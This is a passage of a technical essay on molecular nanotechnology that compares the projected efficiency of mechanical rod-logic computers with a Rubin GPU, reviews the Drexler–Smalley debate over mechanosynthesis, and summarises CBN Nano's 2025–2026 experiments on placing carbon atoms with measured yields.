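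Thousands of error-free runs are far too few to show that a computer would be reliable, because Drexler's sample machine performs 10^15 gate operations every second. The errors at high temperatures allow a rough extrapolation to room temperature, assuming the failure rate follows e^(-E/kT) with a fixed barrier E. A single gate failed about once in 10,000 runs at 1,788 kelvins, which implies an excellent rate of around 10^-24. The best half-adder failed in up to 0.2% of runs at 894 kelvins, which implies a rate of about 10^-8, or several errors a second at a gigahertz. A useful computer would need better circuits or a way to correct its errors.

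Merkle and colleagues expect their clock to prevent some of these problems, because at any moment locked parts keep forces from travelling more than two stages along a circuit. They have not simulated a complete circuit at the molecular scale, so nobody knows its error rate.

### Speed, power and data

Mechanical signals are slow. Rintamaki uses a speed of 1.7 kilometres per second from Drexler's chapter on computers, at which a signal takes 0.6 nanoseconds to cross a micrometre. That is fast enough for a computer 0.4 micrometres wide with a gigahertz clock, but a large machine would have to be made of many small computers working in parallel. Freitas accepts that electronic devices could switch 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than mechanical ones.

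Packed together and running at full speed, those computers would release about 10^12 watts per cubic metre, or a megawatt per cubic centimetre. Drexler's proposed cooling system would remove 100 kilowatts per cubic centimetre, so the computers could fill only about a tenth of the space. The coolant is a liquid carrying particles of ice. At the heat capacity Rintamaki quotes, removing 100 kilowatts would take 0.8 litres of coolant per second.

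The clock also has to deliver energy to every gate and recover most of it. Merkle and colleagues suggest using cams or electrical actuators, but their figure for the energy used by a lock leaves out the energy these would lose. Seet and colleagues also leave out the energy used by their external drive. They argue that it becomes negligible if one drive operates a great many circuits at once, which is reasonable for identical circuits doing the same steps.

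For input and output, Merkle and colleagues propose connecting the links to ordinary electronics, for example by having a link move one plate of a capacitor or tilt a mirror. Such a connection could easily use more energy than the computer itself. Recent high-bandwidth memory uses 3.4 picojoules to transfer one bit. At that rate, each bit transferred would take as much energy as 57,000 cycles of Drexler's sample computer. The machine would therefore have to perform many operations on each piece of data, or keep nearly all its data in mechanical memory.

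### Comparison with a 2026 accelerator

At its 8-bit peak, a Rubin GPU performs about 1.75 × 10^16 FLOP a second, or 7.6 × 10^12 per joule. Drexler's figure of 10^16 is for instructions, not FLOP. An instruction is one step of a program. It may add two numbers or copy one, but a single instruction on a GPU can start thousands of multiplications. A gate operation is much smaller than an instruction or a FLOP, since it only combines a few bits.

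Freitas equates the sample computer's 10^9 operations a second with about one gigaflop. On that basis, matching one Rubin GPU would take 17.5 million of these computers, which would together draw about one watt. But each computer has a million gates, and a circuit that multiplies two 8-bit numbers and adds the result to a running total needs only about 1,000. In an AI accelerator built from the same gates, each gate operation would take 6 × 10^-23 joules, including its share of the register and other losses. A multiplication and an addition, which count as two FLOP, would then together take 6 × 10^-20 joules.

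| How to convert rod logic to 8-bit FLOP | FLOP per joule | Gain over a Rubin GPU | Power to match one Rubin GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| One instruction counts as one FLOP | 1.7 × 10^16 | 2,200-fold | 1 W |
| 1,000 gate operations per multiplication and addition | 3.3 × 10^19 | 4.4 million-fold | 0.5 mW |
| The same, with ten times as many gates for control and other overhead | 3.3 × 10^18 | 440,000-fold | 5 mW |
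| 1,000 gate operations, each erasing 0.1 to 1 bit | 7 × 10^17 to 7 × 10^18 | 90,000-fold to 900,000-fold | 3–25 mW |

The choice of conversion changes the result by a factor of 2,000. The first row underestimates an accelerator's efficiency because it runs a whole general-purpose processor for every operation. The second overestimates it because it leaves no gates for anything except arithmetic. All four rows favour rod logic, since the GPU's power includes its memory and control circuits, while the rod logic figures include no links to the outside world. Even if the third row overstates the predicted gain a hundredfold, the machine would still be thousands of times more efficient than a Rubin GPU.

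### What a prototype would have to show

Merkle and colleagues describe larger versions of their computer that existing methods could produce. They calculate that a chip 2.8 centimetres square, made by standard microfabrication with features two micrometres wide, could hold the equivalent of 2,200 transistors, about as many as Intel's 4004 processor of 1971. Building such a chip would test the logic and the clock, but measuring its friction would reveal little about friction in molecular joints.

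More complete simulations would be a cheap next step. *MSEP* introduces an open-source program for designing and simulating molecular machines that nobody can build yet. Researchers could use such tools to simulate several connected locks and the clock that drives them, and measure the energy losses that Hogg and colleagues could not measure by simulating a single joint.

A physical test of the efficiency claim would need a large array of molecular locks, connected in chains and driven by a shared clock in a vacuum. A billion locks running at 100 megahertz would release about 2.4 nanowatts of heat if joint friction were the only loss, 1 to 11 microwatts if they had the Q factors of microscope cantilevers, and 290 microwatts if each lock lost the Landauer minimum for one bit per cycle. Engineers would have to include the clock's heat in the total, run the array at several speeds and count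 the errors. A total well below 290 microwatts, with the energy per operation falling as the clock slowed, would confirm that molecular machinery can compute below the Landauer limit.

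## The dispute over building structures atom by atom

The molecular computers that Drexler and Merkle designed need parts with nearly every atom in a specified place, and chemists have no general way to make such parts. The proposed method is mechanosynthesis, in which a machine presses reactive molecules together at chosen positions. Scientists have argued for decades about whether it could produce anything as complicated as a computer.

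### How a tool would place an atom

In mechanosynthesis, a stiff arm carries one reactive molecule to one site, whereas in ordinary chemistry molecules collide at random and the product depends on which collisions react most easily. Drexler illustrated this in a printed debate with the chemist Richard Smalley (Baum 2003, *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*). In his example, a double bond holds a carbon atom on the end of the tool. The arm pushes that atom into a strained double bond on the workpiece, where it attaches. The arm then twists by 90 degrees, which breaks one of the two bonds to the tool, and pulls away to break the other, leaving the carbon atom on the workpiece.

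A full cycle takes more steps, because hydrogen atoms cover the workpiece and stop it from reacting with whatever touches it. Richard Jones, a British physicist, listed the steps in *Quotations for the week*, a post on his blog Soft Machines. One tool strips the hydrogen from a chosen point. The arm then fetches a building block, moves it to that point and bonds it there, and a last step replaces the hydrogen if necessary.

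Drexler chose diamondoid, a stiff, diamond-like material, partly because heat jostles floppy molecules, according to the Foresight Institute, which he co-founded. Hydrogen-covered diamond is also one of the few solids whose surface atoms do not shift into a new pattern, called a reconstruction. Such a shift would leave the atoms out of position for the tool. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham and a critic of Drexler, called hydrogen-covered diamond a very good choice in a comment on Soft Machines' *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*.

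### Why the arms have to be small

Existing instruments are far too slow for manufacturing. A scanning probe microscope can move single atoms with a sharp tip. A typical one weighs about two kilograms and performs ten automated operations a second, according to the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a group that promoted Drexler's ideas. If each operation added one carbon atom, the microscope would need 3 × 10^17 years to build an object as heavy as itself, more than 20 million times the age of the universe.

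Drexler's solution is to shrink the arm. Moving parts a million times smaller can cycle a million times as often, so each kilogram of machinery produces a million times as much. Rintamaki says Drexler's arm contains four million atoms. If the arm placed one atom per operation at Drexler's target of a million operations a second, it would take four seconds to place as many atoms as it contains.

In Drexler's factory, the smallest devices would make molecular parts, and conveyors would pass them to larger arms that joined them into larger pieces. The final products would be big enough to hold and could include another factory. To build the first factory, he proposed starting with molecules that assemble themselves in liquid, using them to gain some control over chemical reactions, and then using that control to build better machines. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle preferred to start directly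 with a scanning probe microscope and diamond.

### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the carbon molecules called fullerenes, rejected the whole idea. In Scientific American's *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* (2001), he asked how soon such nanometre-scale robots would appear and answered "never". A chemical bond depends on the exact positions of all the atoms nearby, so he argued, in excerpts that Finney (2001) posted to a mailing list, that a machine inserting one atom must also control its neighbours. Smalley supposed that this would take a separate arm for each atom, and that the arms, being made of atoms themselves, could not all fit into a space one nanometre wide. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. He also described a "sticky fingers" problem, in which an atom would bond to the arm and often fail to come off in the right place.

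In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), Freitas and Merkle replied that Smalley had overestimated how many fingers a reaction needs. He had said that five to fifteen atoms take part in an ordinary reaction. But many reactions have only two reactants, and one can sit on a surface while a single tool moves the other. Drexler added that the remaining atoms need no fingers because their own bonds hold them in place. Freitas and Merkle also argued that even if some tools failed to let go of their atoms, it wouldn't follow that all tools would.

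These replies resolve the fat fingers problem as Smalley stated it. Laboratories have also made single bonds with a single tip, and Somewhereville's *Frontiers of Longevity Science* credits the company CBN Nano Technologies with the first reported deposits of carbon pairs by mechanosynthesis, in 2026. Stickiness is a more serious problem because it must be solved separately for each tool. When the arm pulls back, it strains the bonds on both sides of its cargo, and the wrong ones may break. Freitas and Merkle simulated a tool meant to leave a pair of carbon atoms on diamond. According to a commenter on Soft Machines' *Is mechanosynthesis feasible?*, the work took five years of processor time and the tool succeeded about 20% of the time. In later simulations by the same group, a version with germanium atoms succeeded every time, which shows how much the predicted reliability depended on the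 method of simulation.

### Can precise chemistry work without water?

In the 2003 exchange, Drexler wrote that his machines, like enzymes and ribosomes, did not need the fingers Smalley had described. Smalley accepted that enzymes can do precise chemistry, but pointed out that they work in water, so they can't make anything that water would destroy. Living things do not make crystals of silicon, steel or copper. Smalley asked what would replace water if Drexler's machines did not use it.

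Drexler answered that mechanical positioning would control the reactions. A machine can keep molecules apart until they are meant to react, which prevents most side reactions. It can also hold them in the best orientation while their natural vibrations bring them together more than a trillion times a second. Other chemical groups fixed near the site could imitate the effects of a solvent or a catalyst. He expected well-chosen molecules to allow about a million steps a second, as reliable as switching in a digital computer.

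Smalley was not convinced. He wrote that pushing two molecules together will usually cause a reaction, but seldom the right one, because the atoms must follow a particular path through a space of many dimensions. He thought the conditions and products that would work reliably made up "a very, very short list".

Smalley's claim about water was weak. In a letter reproduced in Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* (2004), Drexler wrote that he had found no scientist willing to endorse it. Smalley also never calculated why any particular dry reaction would fail. Manufacturers already grow diamond from hot gas, as Drexler mentioned in his reply, but this only partly supports him because the process doesn't require anyone to choose where each atom goes. When Smalley asked for the new chemistry, Drexler offered general principles and a reference to *Nanosystems*,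 but no set of reactions for a specific product with an error rate for each.

A few tools for adding and removing carbon and hydrogen might still be enough to make most of a computer, because the links and joints that Merkle and colleagues propose are mostly carbon. Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation* made a much broader claim that is harder to defend, that assemblers could build almost anything. In IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly*, Moriarty said that Smalley had misunderstood important parts of the proposal. But Moriarty also said he had never seen why a scheme designed around diamond should extend to nearly every other material.

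### How far heat moves the tool

If the tool behaves like a weight on a spring of stiffness s, thermal motion gives it an average energy of ½kT in each direction. Setting ½sσ² equal to ½kT gives the typical displacement σ:

σ = √(kT/s) = √(4.1 × 10^-21 J ÷ 10 N/m) ≈ 2 × 10^-11 m = 0.02 nm

This is for a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre and a temperature of 300 kelvins. Carbon–carbon bonds in diamond are about 0.15 nanometres long, so the tool typically strays by about an eighth of a bond length. The table gives the chance that, at any given moment, the tool is off by more than half a bond length along one axis.

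| Stiffness | Typical displacement at 300 K | Chance of being off by more than 0.075 nm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 N/m | 0.064 nm | 24% |
| 3.3 N/m | 0.035 nm | 3% |
| 10 N/m | 0.020 nm | 1 in 4,400 |
| 20 N/m | 0.014 nm | 1 in 5 million |

Doubling the stiffness cuts the error rate by a factor of more than a thousand. Cooling to the temperature of liquid nitrogen also helps by halving the displacement. Half a bond length is a strict standard, because the nearest hydrogen-bearing atoms on a diamond surface are about 0.25 nanometres apart. A tool with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre would stray more than halfway from one to the next only about once in a billion tries.

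In Soft Machines' *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*, Jones accepted Drexler's method for calculating the effect of shaking, but objected that Drexler had applied it only to the tip of one arm, when the supports in a real machine would shake too. A chain of flexible parts is less stiff than any single part in it. If the tool, the arm and the mounting each had a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, their combined stiffness would be 3.3, and the chance of a large error would rise from 1 in 4,400 to about 1 in 30. Jones asked for simulations of complete mechanisms in which the mountings also move.

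A commenter on *the hard limits of hard nanotech* replied that microscopes have positioned atoms precisely at room temperature for decades. That is good evidence that a single controlled reaction is possible despite heat. But these microscopes have large, rigid frames, while Drexler's arm would have to be almost as steady with a frame of a few million atoms.

### Jones's other objections

Jones also doubted that the parts would keep their shape. Designers use software that treats a structure as stable if each atom has the right number of bonds and no bond is badly distorted. But small machine parts are nearly all surface, and many have strained bonds. He cited evidence that some tiny diamonds form a surface layer of graphite-like carbon.

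Freitas and Merkle (2008), in *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology*, answered that most diamond nanocrystals do not turn to graphite if other atoms properly cap their surfaces. The commenter on *the hard limits of hard nanotech* gave the example of adamantane, a cage of ten carbon atoms capped with hydrogen, which can melt at 270°C and recrystallize unharmed. These are good answers for compact shapes, but Jones's doubts were mostly about gears and other odd shapes, each of which needs its own quantum-mechanical calculation.

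Friction and sticking get worse at small scales because small parts have more surface relative to their volume. Jones wrote that Drexler's estimates of sliding friction were much too low where researchers could compare them with detailed simulations. Freitas and Merkle replied that surfaces slide very easily when their atoms don't line up, as experiments have confirmed. Merkle's later joint-based computer avoids most of the problem.

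The factory would also need an extremely good vacuum, since a stray molecule of water or oxygen could ruin a tool. Yet it would have to take in raw material from outside. Drexler sketched a mill that would admit only chosen molecules, and his supporters cited the pumps in cell membranes as proof that such sorting is possible. Jones replied that those pumps must be flexible to work and that they let some wrong molecules through.

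The required purity is extreme. Making a kilogram of diamond from acetylene, which has two carbon atoms per molecule, would take 2.5 × 10^25 molecules. If one in a billion were a contaminant, 2.5 × 10^16 contaminants would reach the entrance. Six filters in a row, each stopping 999 out of every 1,000, would probably keep them all out. Sorting in stages could therefore work in principle, but someone would first have to design a rigid filter that effective.

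Jones thinks cells are a better model for nanotechnology than factories are. He explained in a 2014 interview with the grant-maker Open Philanthropy that the parts of a cell assemble themselves and its motors exploit random thermal motion. He and Drexler agree that soft machines like those in biology are the more promising place to start. They disagree about the next stage, because Jones sees no way to get from soft machines in water to hard machines in a vacuum. Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, who defended Drexler in many of these debates, argued that rigid machines would let engineers design predictable parts and avoid the complexity of biology.

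Jones found no obvious violation of physical law in *Nanosystems*, but he thought its machines would be much harder to build than their supporters believed. He wrote that, as a referee, he would reject a $50 million proposal to develop them but suggest $2 million for studies of his six challenges.

### Moriarty, Phoenix and the first tool

Moriarty and Phoenix debated the narrower question of how to make the first diamond-building tool in 56 pages of letters, which Jones published in 2005. Freitas had proposed fixing the tool molecule to a surface and growing a diamond handle on it from hot gas. The Kurzweil Library's *How To Make a Nanodiamond* describes a later patent application for this method. The handle had to grow as an upside-down pyramid with the molecule at its point, and Moriarty saw no reason why the crystal would take that shape. Phoenix pointed to Freitas's second method, pressing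 a broken microscope tip onto the molecule and pulling the molecule off the surface. But Freitas had written that this would give poor control over how many molecules attached and at what angle.

Even with good tools, an operator has to find the right atom again after every tool change. One tool removes a hydrogen atom, and a different one must then bring carbon to exactly the same spot. A microscope with two tips would avoid the swap, but both tips would still need fresh molecules after each use. A commenter on a second Soft Machines post about the debate suggested using tiny pits in the surface as landmarks, but he estimated that they would bring a new tool only to within tens of nanometres, about a hundred times too far away.

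A version of the fat fingers problem came up again in the same discussion. In one reaction from *Nanosystems*, a tool comes in from the side and bonds to a carbon atom, which loosens that atom's hydrogen. A second tool then comes down from above and takes the hydrogen. Moriarty argued that even tips with a radius of one nanometre would get in each other's way. Hal Finney, who had posted Smalley's article in 2001, replied that Drexler was describing a mature technology and that existing tips were irrelevant. Moriarty answered that surface physics would limit the shape of any tip, however advanced.

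Two round tips of radius r can approach the same point at right angles without touching if each holds its tool molecule at least 0.41r in front of it. For tips with a one-nanometre radius, that is about 0.4 nanometres. A longer molecule would give more clearance but bend more easily, so it would need to be stiff enough to pass the thermal test.

Stray reactions are another difficulty. Freitas and Merkle's own calculations showed that two loaded tools would fuse if they met tip to tip, and that a loaded tool would pull hydrogen off its neighbour. Moriarty wrote that many of his group's experiments had failed because a molecule stuck permanently to the tip. Ian Ollmann, another participant in the Soft Machines discussion, added that a half-built molecule may rearrange itself before the next step, and that a machine needs a way to detect failed steps.

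Phoenix usually answered objections by proposing to change whatever didn't work. For example, he wrote that if a surface reconstructs, engineers can choose a different one. Moriarty objected that nearly all surfaces reconstruct, leaving few alternatives. Phoenix is right that engineers need only one set of reactions that works, but until someone identifies such a set, being able to try alternatives is not evidence that one exists.

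Freitas and Moriarty ended the debate by agreeing to work together, although Moriarty said the debate had made him a firmer critic of molecular manufacturing. The Nanofactory Collaboration, which Freitas and Merkle led, later added Moriarty's and Jones's concerns to its list of unsolved problems.

### What the National Academies concluded

The US Congress asked the National Academies to assess the idea, and their four-page assessment appeared in the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006). According to Open Philanthropy, which later reviewed the subject, the committee identified no specific technical flaw in Drexler's calculations but did not trust them as a guide to what future factories could do. The committee wrote that the range of reactions, error rates, speed and efficiency of such systems "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". It recommended funding experiments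 to test the theoretical models.

Both sides could cite this, but it is closer to Jones's position than to Smalley's. The committee treated feasibility as an open question that experiments would have to settle. Britain's Royal Society was more dismissive and reported no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible. Open Philanthropy thought the Royal Society was mainly criticizing Drexler's earlier idea of free-moving assemblers, so its conclusion may not apply to factories.

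### Four claims of increasing difficulty

Much of this argument is easier to follow if "mechanosynthesis works" is split into four claims. Rintamaki uses a similar series of milestones.

| Claim | Most relevant objections | What would decide it |
|---|---|---|
| A tool can make a chosen bond at a chosen site | Sticky fingers, preparing tips | Repeated trials, with images before and after and a count of failures |
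| Tools can build a three-dimensional part | Surface rearrangement, finding the site again, stray reactions | A part of several hundred atoms whose measured structure matches its design |
| The parts can form a working machine | Friction, shaking supports, lack of a detailed motor design | A machine that runs for billions of cycles, with its heat and wear measured |
| The machines can form a factory that copies itself | Keeping out contaminants, accumulated errors, the path from soft to hard machines | A factory-built factory that builds another from raw materials alone |

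The second claim requires much lower error rates than the first. A tool that works 20% of the time is enough to show that a reaction is possible, but ten such steps in a row would all succeed only once in ten million attempts. For an even chance of a perfect part after 1,000 steps, the error rate must be below 0.07% per step. For the same chance, Drexler's four-million-atom arm, built one atom at a time with no corrections, would need less than one error in about six million steps.

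Inspection would make this much easier. Suppose a machine built the arm from 4,000 parts of 1,000 atoms each and threw away the bad ones. At one error per 1,000 steps, 37% of the parts would be perfect, so each good part would take fewer than three attempts on average. But the machine would have to detect a single misplaced atom, which is the problem Ollmann raised. Phoenix doubted that backup parts were needed at the smallest scale and expected to add them in units larger than about 100 nanometres. That would work only if individual reactions hardly ever failed.

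A self-copying factory must, on average, produce more than one working copy before it wears out. If only a tenth of its copies worked, it would have to build more than ten before wearing out. Success with a single reaction is therefore weak evidence that such a factory would work. Moriarty warned in 2005 that one complete cycle of mechanosynthesis would not "open the flood gates".

How much atom-by-atom manufacturing a hardware leap requires depends on how many computers it needs. Drexler's 400-nanometre sample computer would contain about 11 billion atoms if it were solid diamond. A microscope placing ten atoms a second would take 36 years to build one, and by the most cautious conversion, matching a single Rubin GPU would take 17.5 million of them. About 6,000 of Drexler's arms, each placing a million atoms a second, could build those 17.5 million computers in a year, so one very efficient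 accelerator would not require a factory that copies itself. Matching the 40,000 GPUs of a 100-megawatt datacenter in a year would take about 250 million arms, and nobody has proposed a practical way to make that many except by having the machines build one another.

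## What mechanosynthesis experiments have shown

Drexler and Smalley disagreed about whether a tool can make a chosen bond at a chosen place, which a laboratory can test. CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, has now done this hundreds of times. In papers published since 2025, its researchers removed single hydrogen and silicon atoms from a surface, placed pairs of carbon atoms on it and joined some of the pairs into short chains. Their largest carbon pattern has 18 atoms, and they made it at 4 kelvins, close to absolute zero.

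### From xenon to silicon

Researchers have moved single atoms with scanning probe microscopes since 1990, when Donald Eigler and Erhard Schweizer of IBM positioned xenon atoms on a nickel surface. Xenon hardly reacts with anything, so the tip had no chemical bonds to break. In 2003, Noriaki Oyabu and colleagues removed and replaced single chemically bonded atoms in a silicon surface by mechanical force alone. They pressed on the silicon with the tip of an atomic force microscope, which maps a surface by measuring the force on its tip.

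Most later work on silicon used electrons instead. A scanning tunnelling microscope (STM) holds a sharp tip just above a surface and measures the small current that crosses the gap. At higher voltages, the electrons crossing the gap can knock hydrogen atoms off hydrogen-covered silicon, and molecules from a gas then attach to the bare spots. Researchers have made single-atom transistors this way. But the gas molecules arrive in random orientations, and the method has reached atomic precision with only a few elements, including phosphorus and arsenic.

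Diamond, the material Drexler's supporters wanted most, proved harder. In 2008 Freitas and Merkle published a theoretical set of tools for building it. According to Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, an overview for people interested in cryonics, Freitas and Merkle's calculations over the years covered how such tools would react, how they might fail and how to recharge them. Moriarty tried diamond in the laboratory but switched to silicon after ten months. Silicon suits an STM much better because it conducts electricity when doped and physicists have studied its surface for decades.

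Freitas and Merkle's programme continued at Nanofactory Corporation. Damian Allis, who had co-written the simulation of friction in molecular joints, joined the company in 2008. According to his website, Somewhereville, the Canadian Bank Note Company bought it in 2017, and it became CBN Nano Technologies. Freitas and Merkle co-wrote its main experimental papers, which also use silicon.

### How the inverted microscope works

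An ordinary STM tip makes a poor chemical tool because its user seldom knows exactly which atoms are at the end, and touching the surface can rearrange them. Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) solved this in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* by swapping the roles of tip and surface. Their tip is a silicon pyramid whose flat top, tens of nanometres across, is the building site. The tools are molecules scattered over the silicon surface opposite.

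Each tool is a molecule with a rigid cage of atoms, three legs that bond to the surface, and a reactive group on top, capped by a protective iodine atom. When the microscope's flat tip passes over an upright molecule, current flows through the molecule, which acts as a very fine probe of known structure, and the microscope records an image of the tip. Somewhereville's *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025) describes an earlier tool from the company that carries a single carbon atom with two hydrogens, nearly the smallest building block for carbon structures.

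The first reaction was the removal of a hydrogen atom from the tip. The operator chose a molecule and raised the voltage until its iodine cap came off, leaving a carbon atom with an unused bond. The operator then lined up this atom with the target, set the voltage to zero and moved the two surfaces 200 picometres (0.2 nanometres) closer together, adding 50 picometres on each new attempt. In the example Barrera and colleagues describe, the hydrogen transferred at 350 picometres. They calculate that the transfer releases about 2 electronvolts. When the surfaces are farther apart, an energy barrier prevents the transfer, but the barrier vanishes as they approach, so the reaction needs no heat.

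The tool removed an atom in 27 of 28 trials, but only 20 of those removals took the intended atom. A second removal beside the first worked in all 24 trials and hit the target in 21. At these rates, both removals would take the right atom about 63% of the time. In the one failed trial, the tool seems to have broken between attempts. The next push went too deep and stripped hydrogen from a large area, so the team had to recoat the tip.

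Preparing the tip also became much more reliable. Forming a crystalline silicon tip inside the microscope had taken the company from a few hours to a month. It prepares the newer tips by heating them at 1,200°C for five minutes, and can clean them the same way at least a dozen times.

The inverted arrangement removes an obstacle that Moriarty and Phoenix had discussed, the difficulty of finding the same atom again after changing tools. The workpiece moves from one molecule to the next, and each new molecule produces an image of the same site before reacting there.

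### Adding carbon

Building a machine requires adding atoms, not just removing them. In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of tool to add carbon, two atoms at a time, to a hydrogen-covered tip at 4 kelvins.

The researchers first used voltage pulses to remove two hydrogen atoms, one on either side of a groove in the silicon surface, leaving two silicon atoms bare. They stripped the iodine cap from a tool well away from the building site, then positioned the tool under the middle of the groove. With the voltage at zero, they brought the surfaces together in 50-picometre steps and took an image after each attempt. In their simulation, one of the tool's two carbon atoms bonds to a bare silicon atom as the surfaces approach. As the surfaces separate, the bond between the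 carbon pair and a germanium atom in the tool's cage breaks. The free end of the pair then bends over and bonds to the other bare silicon atom.

They repeated this with fresh tools, placing two pairs side by side and then lengthening each into a chain of four carbon atoms. The table gives the yield of each step.

| Step | Successes | Yield | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place a carbon pair | 184 of 197 | 93% | 89–96% |
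| Place another pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% | 91–99% |
| Lengthen one pair to four carbons | 45 of 49 | 92% | 81–97% |
| Lengthen the other pair to four carbons | 27 of 32 | 84% | 68–93% |

Multiplying these yields gives a 70% chance of completing the eight-carbon structure without a mistake. The team also arranged nine pairs in an X to make the 18-atom pattern. At 93% per pair, nine in a row would succeed about half the time. Once in place, the pairs stayed unchanged for days to weeks at 4 kelvins.

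Of the 351 transfers in the table, 24 failed. In nine, the tool took a hydrogen atom from the surface instead of leaving its carbon. Eleven produced isolated features that the team could not explain. The last step also repeatedly produced one unwanted structure, probably because the new carbon bonded to the finished chain next door. Such crowding would be a serious problem in a dense part. But with only 32 trials, some of the drop to 84% could be due to chance.

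Smalley had worried that atoms would stick to the tool, and calculations by Cowie and colleagues gave this some support. They put the strength of the carbon–germanium bond at 5.200 electronvolts and that of the carbon–silicon bond at 5.139, so the carbon should have been slightly more likely to stay on the tool. In the experiments it nearly always stayed on the silicon. The team needed the experiment to find out which bond would break, because a difference of about 1% is too small for such calculations to settle.

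### Removing silicon

A companion paper, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026), tested the same tool on silicon without a hydrogen coating. The tool left its carbon pair behind in only 107 of 197 trials (54%), and in many of the others it pulled a silicon atom out of the surface. Even successful transfers could leave the pair in any of three positions. The team could aim for a particular structure only if building it took about five steps or fewer.

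The tool was the same as in the 93% result, so most of the improvement must have come from preparing the surface. On bare silicon, every surface atom can react, but a hydrogen coating blocks nearly all of them and leaves the carbon two obvious places to attach.

Blue and colleagues then redesigned the tool to only remove silicon. They replaced the germanium atom in its cage with carbon, which raised the calculated strength of the bond holding the carbon pair from 5.21 to 5.49 electronvolts. They also shortened the tool's legs so that it could attach to the surface in fewer ways. The new tool removed silicon in 63 of 63 trials at 4 kelvins and in 100 of 100 at 77 kelvins, the temperature of liquid nitrogen. This time the chemists correctly predicted the effect of the change, helped by a much larger difference in bond strength.

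The researchers used this tool to remove about ten silicon atoms in sequence, making an L-shaped pit. Sometimes a single operation dislodged two atoms and left one loose on the surface. In one such case, they noticed the stray atom in the image and removed it with another tool. This is a simple form of error correction, which a factory would have to do automatically and very often.

The success at 77 kelvins is encouraging because heat moves a tool several times further at that temperature than at 4 kelvins. Neither paper reports carbon transfers above 4 kelvins.

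### Follow-up work and replication

An STM image doesn't identify chemical elements directly, so Cowie and colleagues inferred their products from the images, simulations and changes in each tool's own imaging after a reaction. In *Electron-Induced Formation of C2 on Si(100) from Acetylene and Ethylene*, MacLean, Savoie and colleagues (2026) used electrons to knock the hydrogen off acetylene, a molecule with two carbon and two hydrogen atoms. This left carbon pairs in the same three positions that Blue and colleagues had reported, including the one across a groove. The result makes the identification of the carbon pairs more convincing, but it doesn't test mechanosynthesis itself, because the electron method can't choose where the acetylene lands.

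The company is also adding to its list of reactions. *Additive Mechanosynthesis of C2H Moieties on Si(100):H Using Inverted-Mode STM* (Rohe, 2026) reports transfers that produce carbon pairs with one or two hydrogen atoms attached. These groups are closer to what a diamond-like part would need, since its surface must end in hydrogen or something similar. A pair with hydrogen at only one end has two different ends, so the tool also has to control which way round it attaches.

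All of these results come from one company. Blue and colleagues disclose that every author works or has worked there and that the company has filed patents on parts of the work. They also disclose that the underlying data are not public. No outside laboratory appears to have repeated the carbon transfers as of early December 2026. Biostasis, which is enthusiastic about the results, also lists independent replication as an open question.

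That is a good reason for some caution about the exact yields, but a weaker reason to doubt that the reactions happen, because the company has reported several related reactions, with hundreds of trials and a consistent pattern of failures. The company has also published the structure of its tools, a way to synthesize them and the recipe for its silicon tips, so another group could try to repeat the reactions if it had a low-temperature STM and chemists who can make the molecules.

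### Which older judgements still stand

Smalley claimed that a tool could not reliably release an atom in the right place, which is now wrong for at least one reaction. He also argued that each nearby atom needs its own finger, which is wrong for all of these reactions. Biostasis concludes that both objections were design problems in these limited systems. Smalley also expected the list of reactions that would work reliably to be very short. It is still short but has grown quickly since 2025.

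The National Academies committee wrote in 2006 that nobody could reliably predict the error rates of such systems. Researchers can now measure error rates for a few reactions. Because of the experiments, a 2023 judgement that the field was nearly dead is also out of date. It was a fair reading of the published record at the time, since the company's main experimental papers date from August 2025 or later.

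In an interview quoted by IEEE Spectrum, Moriarty said he did not believe the technique could produce objects large enough to see, in arbitrary materials. No experiment so far comes close to testing that. Mathieu Durand, the company's director of engineering, is also cautious about the field's progress. In the summary of his 2026 conference talk, *A Mechanosynthesis Platform for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, he describes the controlled addition and sequencing of atomic steps as "an important challenge for the field".

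The experiments show that a tool can make a chosen bond at a chosen site, which is the easiest of the four claims that a molecular factory depends on. They have not yet produced a three-dimensional part. The carbon chains lie across a silicon surface, and the longest has four atoms. A diamond-like part needs carbon atoms joined into a rigid cage, each bonded to up to four others.

### How reliable each step would have to be

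If each step succeeds 93% of the time and the operator corrects nothing, the chance that 100 steps all succeed is

0.93^100 ≈ 0.0007, or about 0.07%.

Building a part from 1,000 carbon atoms would take 500 transfers of two atoms each. The failure rate per transfer would have to fall from 7% to about 0.14% for an even chance of finishing the part without a mistake.

Even the perfect record of the silicon-removing tool doesn't show that kind of reliability. After 163 successes and no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1.8%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a run of 100 steps would succeed only about one time in six. To show that a tool fails less than 0.14% of the time, the team would need around 2,200 consecutive successes.

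Correcting mistakes may be easier than avoiding them. If the operator could detect and repair 98% of failures, a 93% yield would be good enough for the 1,000-atom part. The microscope already produces an image after every attempt, so detection is partly in place, but repair is much less developed. The company has removed the stray silicon atom and shown that electrons can switch a carbon pair from one position to another, which MacLean and colleagues suggest might fix misplaced pairs. But some failures, like the push that stripped hydrogen from a large area, would ruin most of the work around them.

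Drexler's four-million-atom arm has more than 200,000 times as many atoms as the largest carbon pattern made so far. Building it in one piece would take two million transfers. At the present yield, a builder would have to repair all but about one in 200,000 failed transfers to have an even chance of a perfect arm. Building it from smaller parts and discarding the defective ones would allow more failures to go unrepaired, but the parts would have to be joined, which no experiment has attempted.

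### How long building would take

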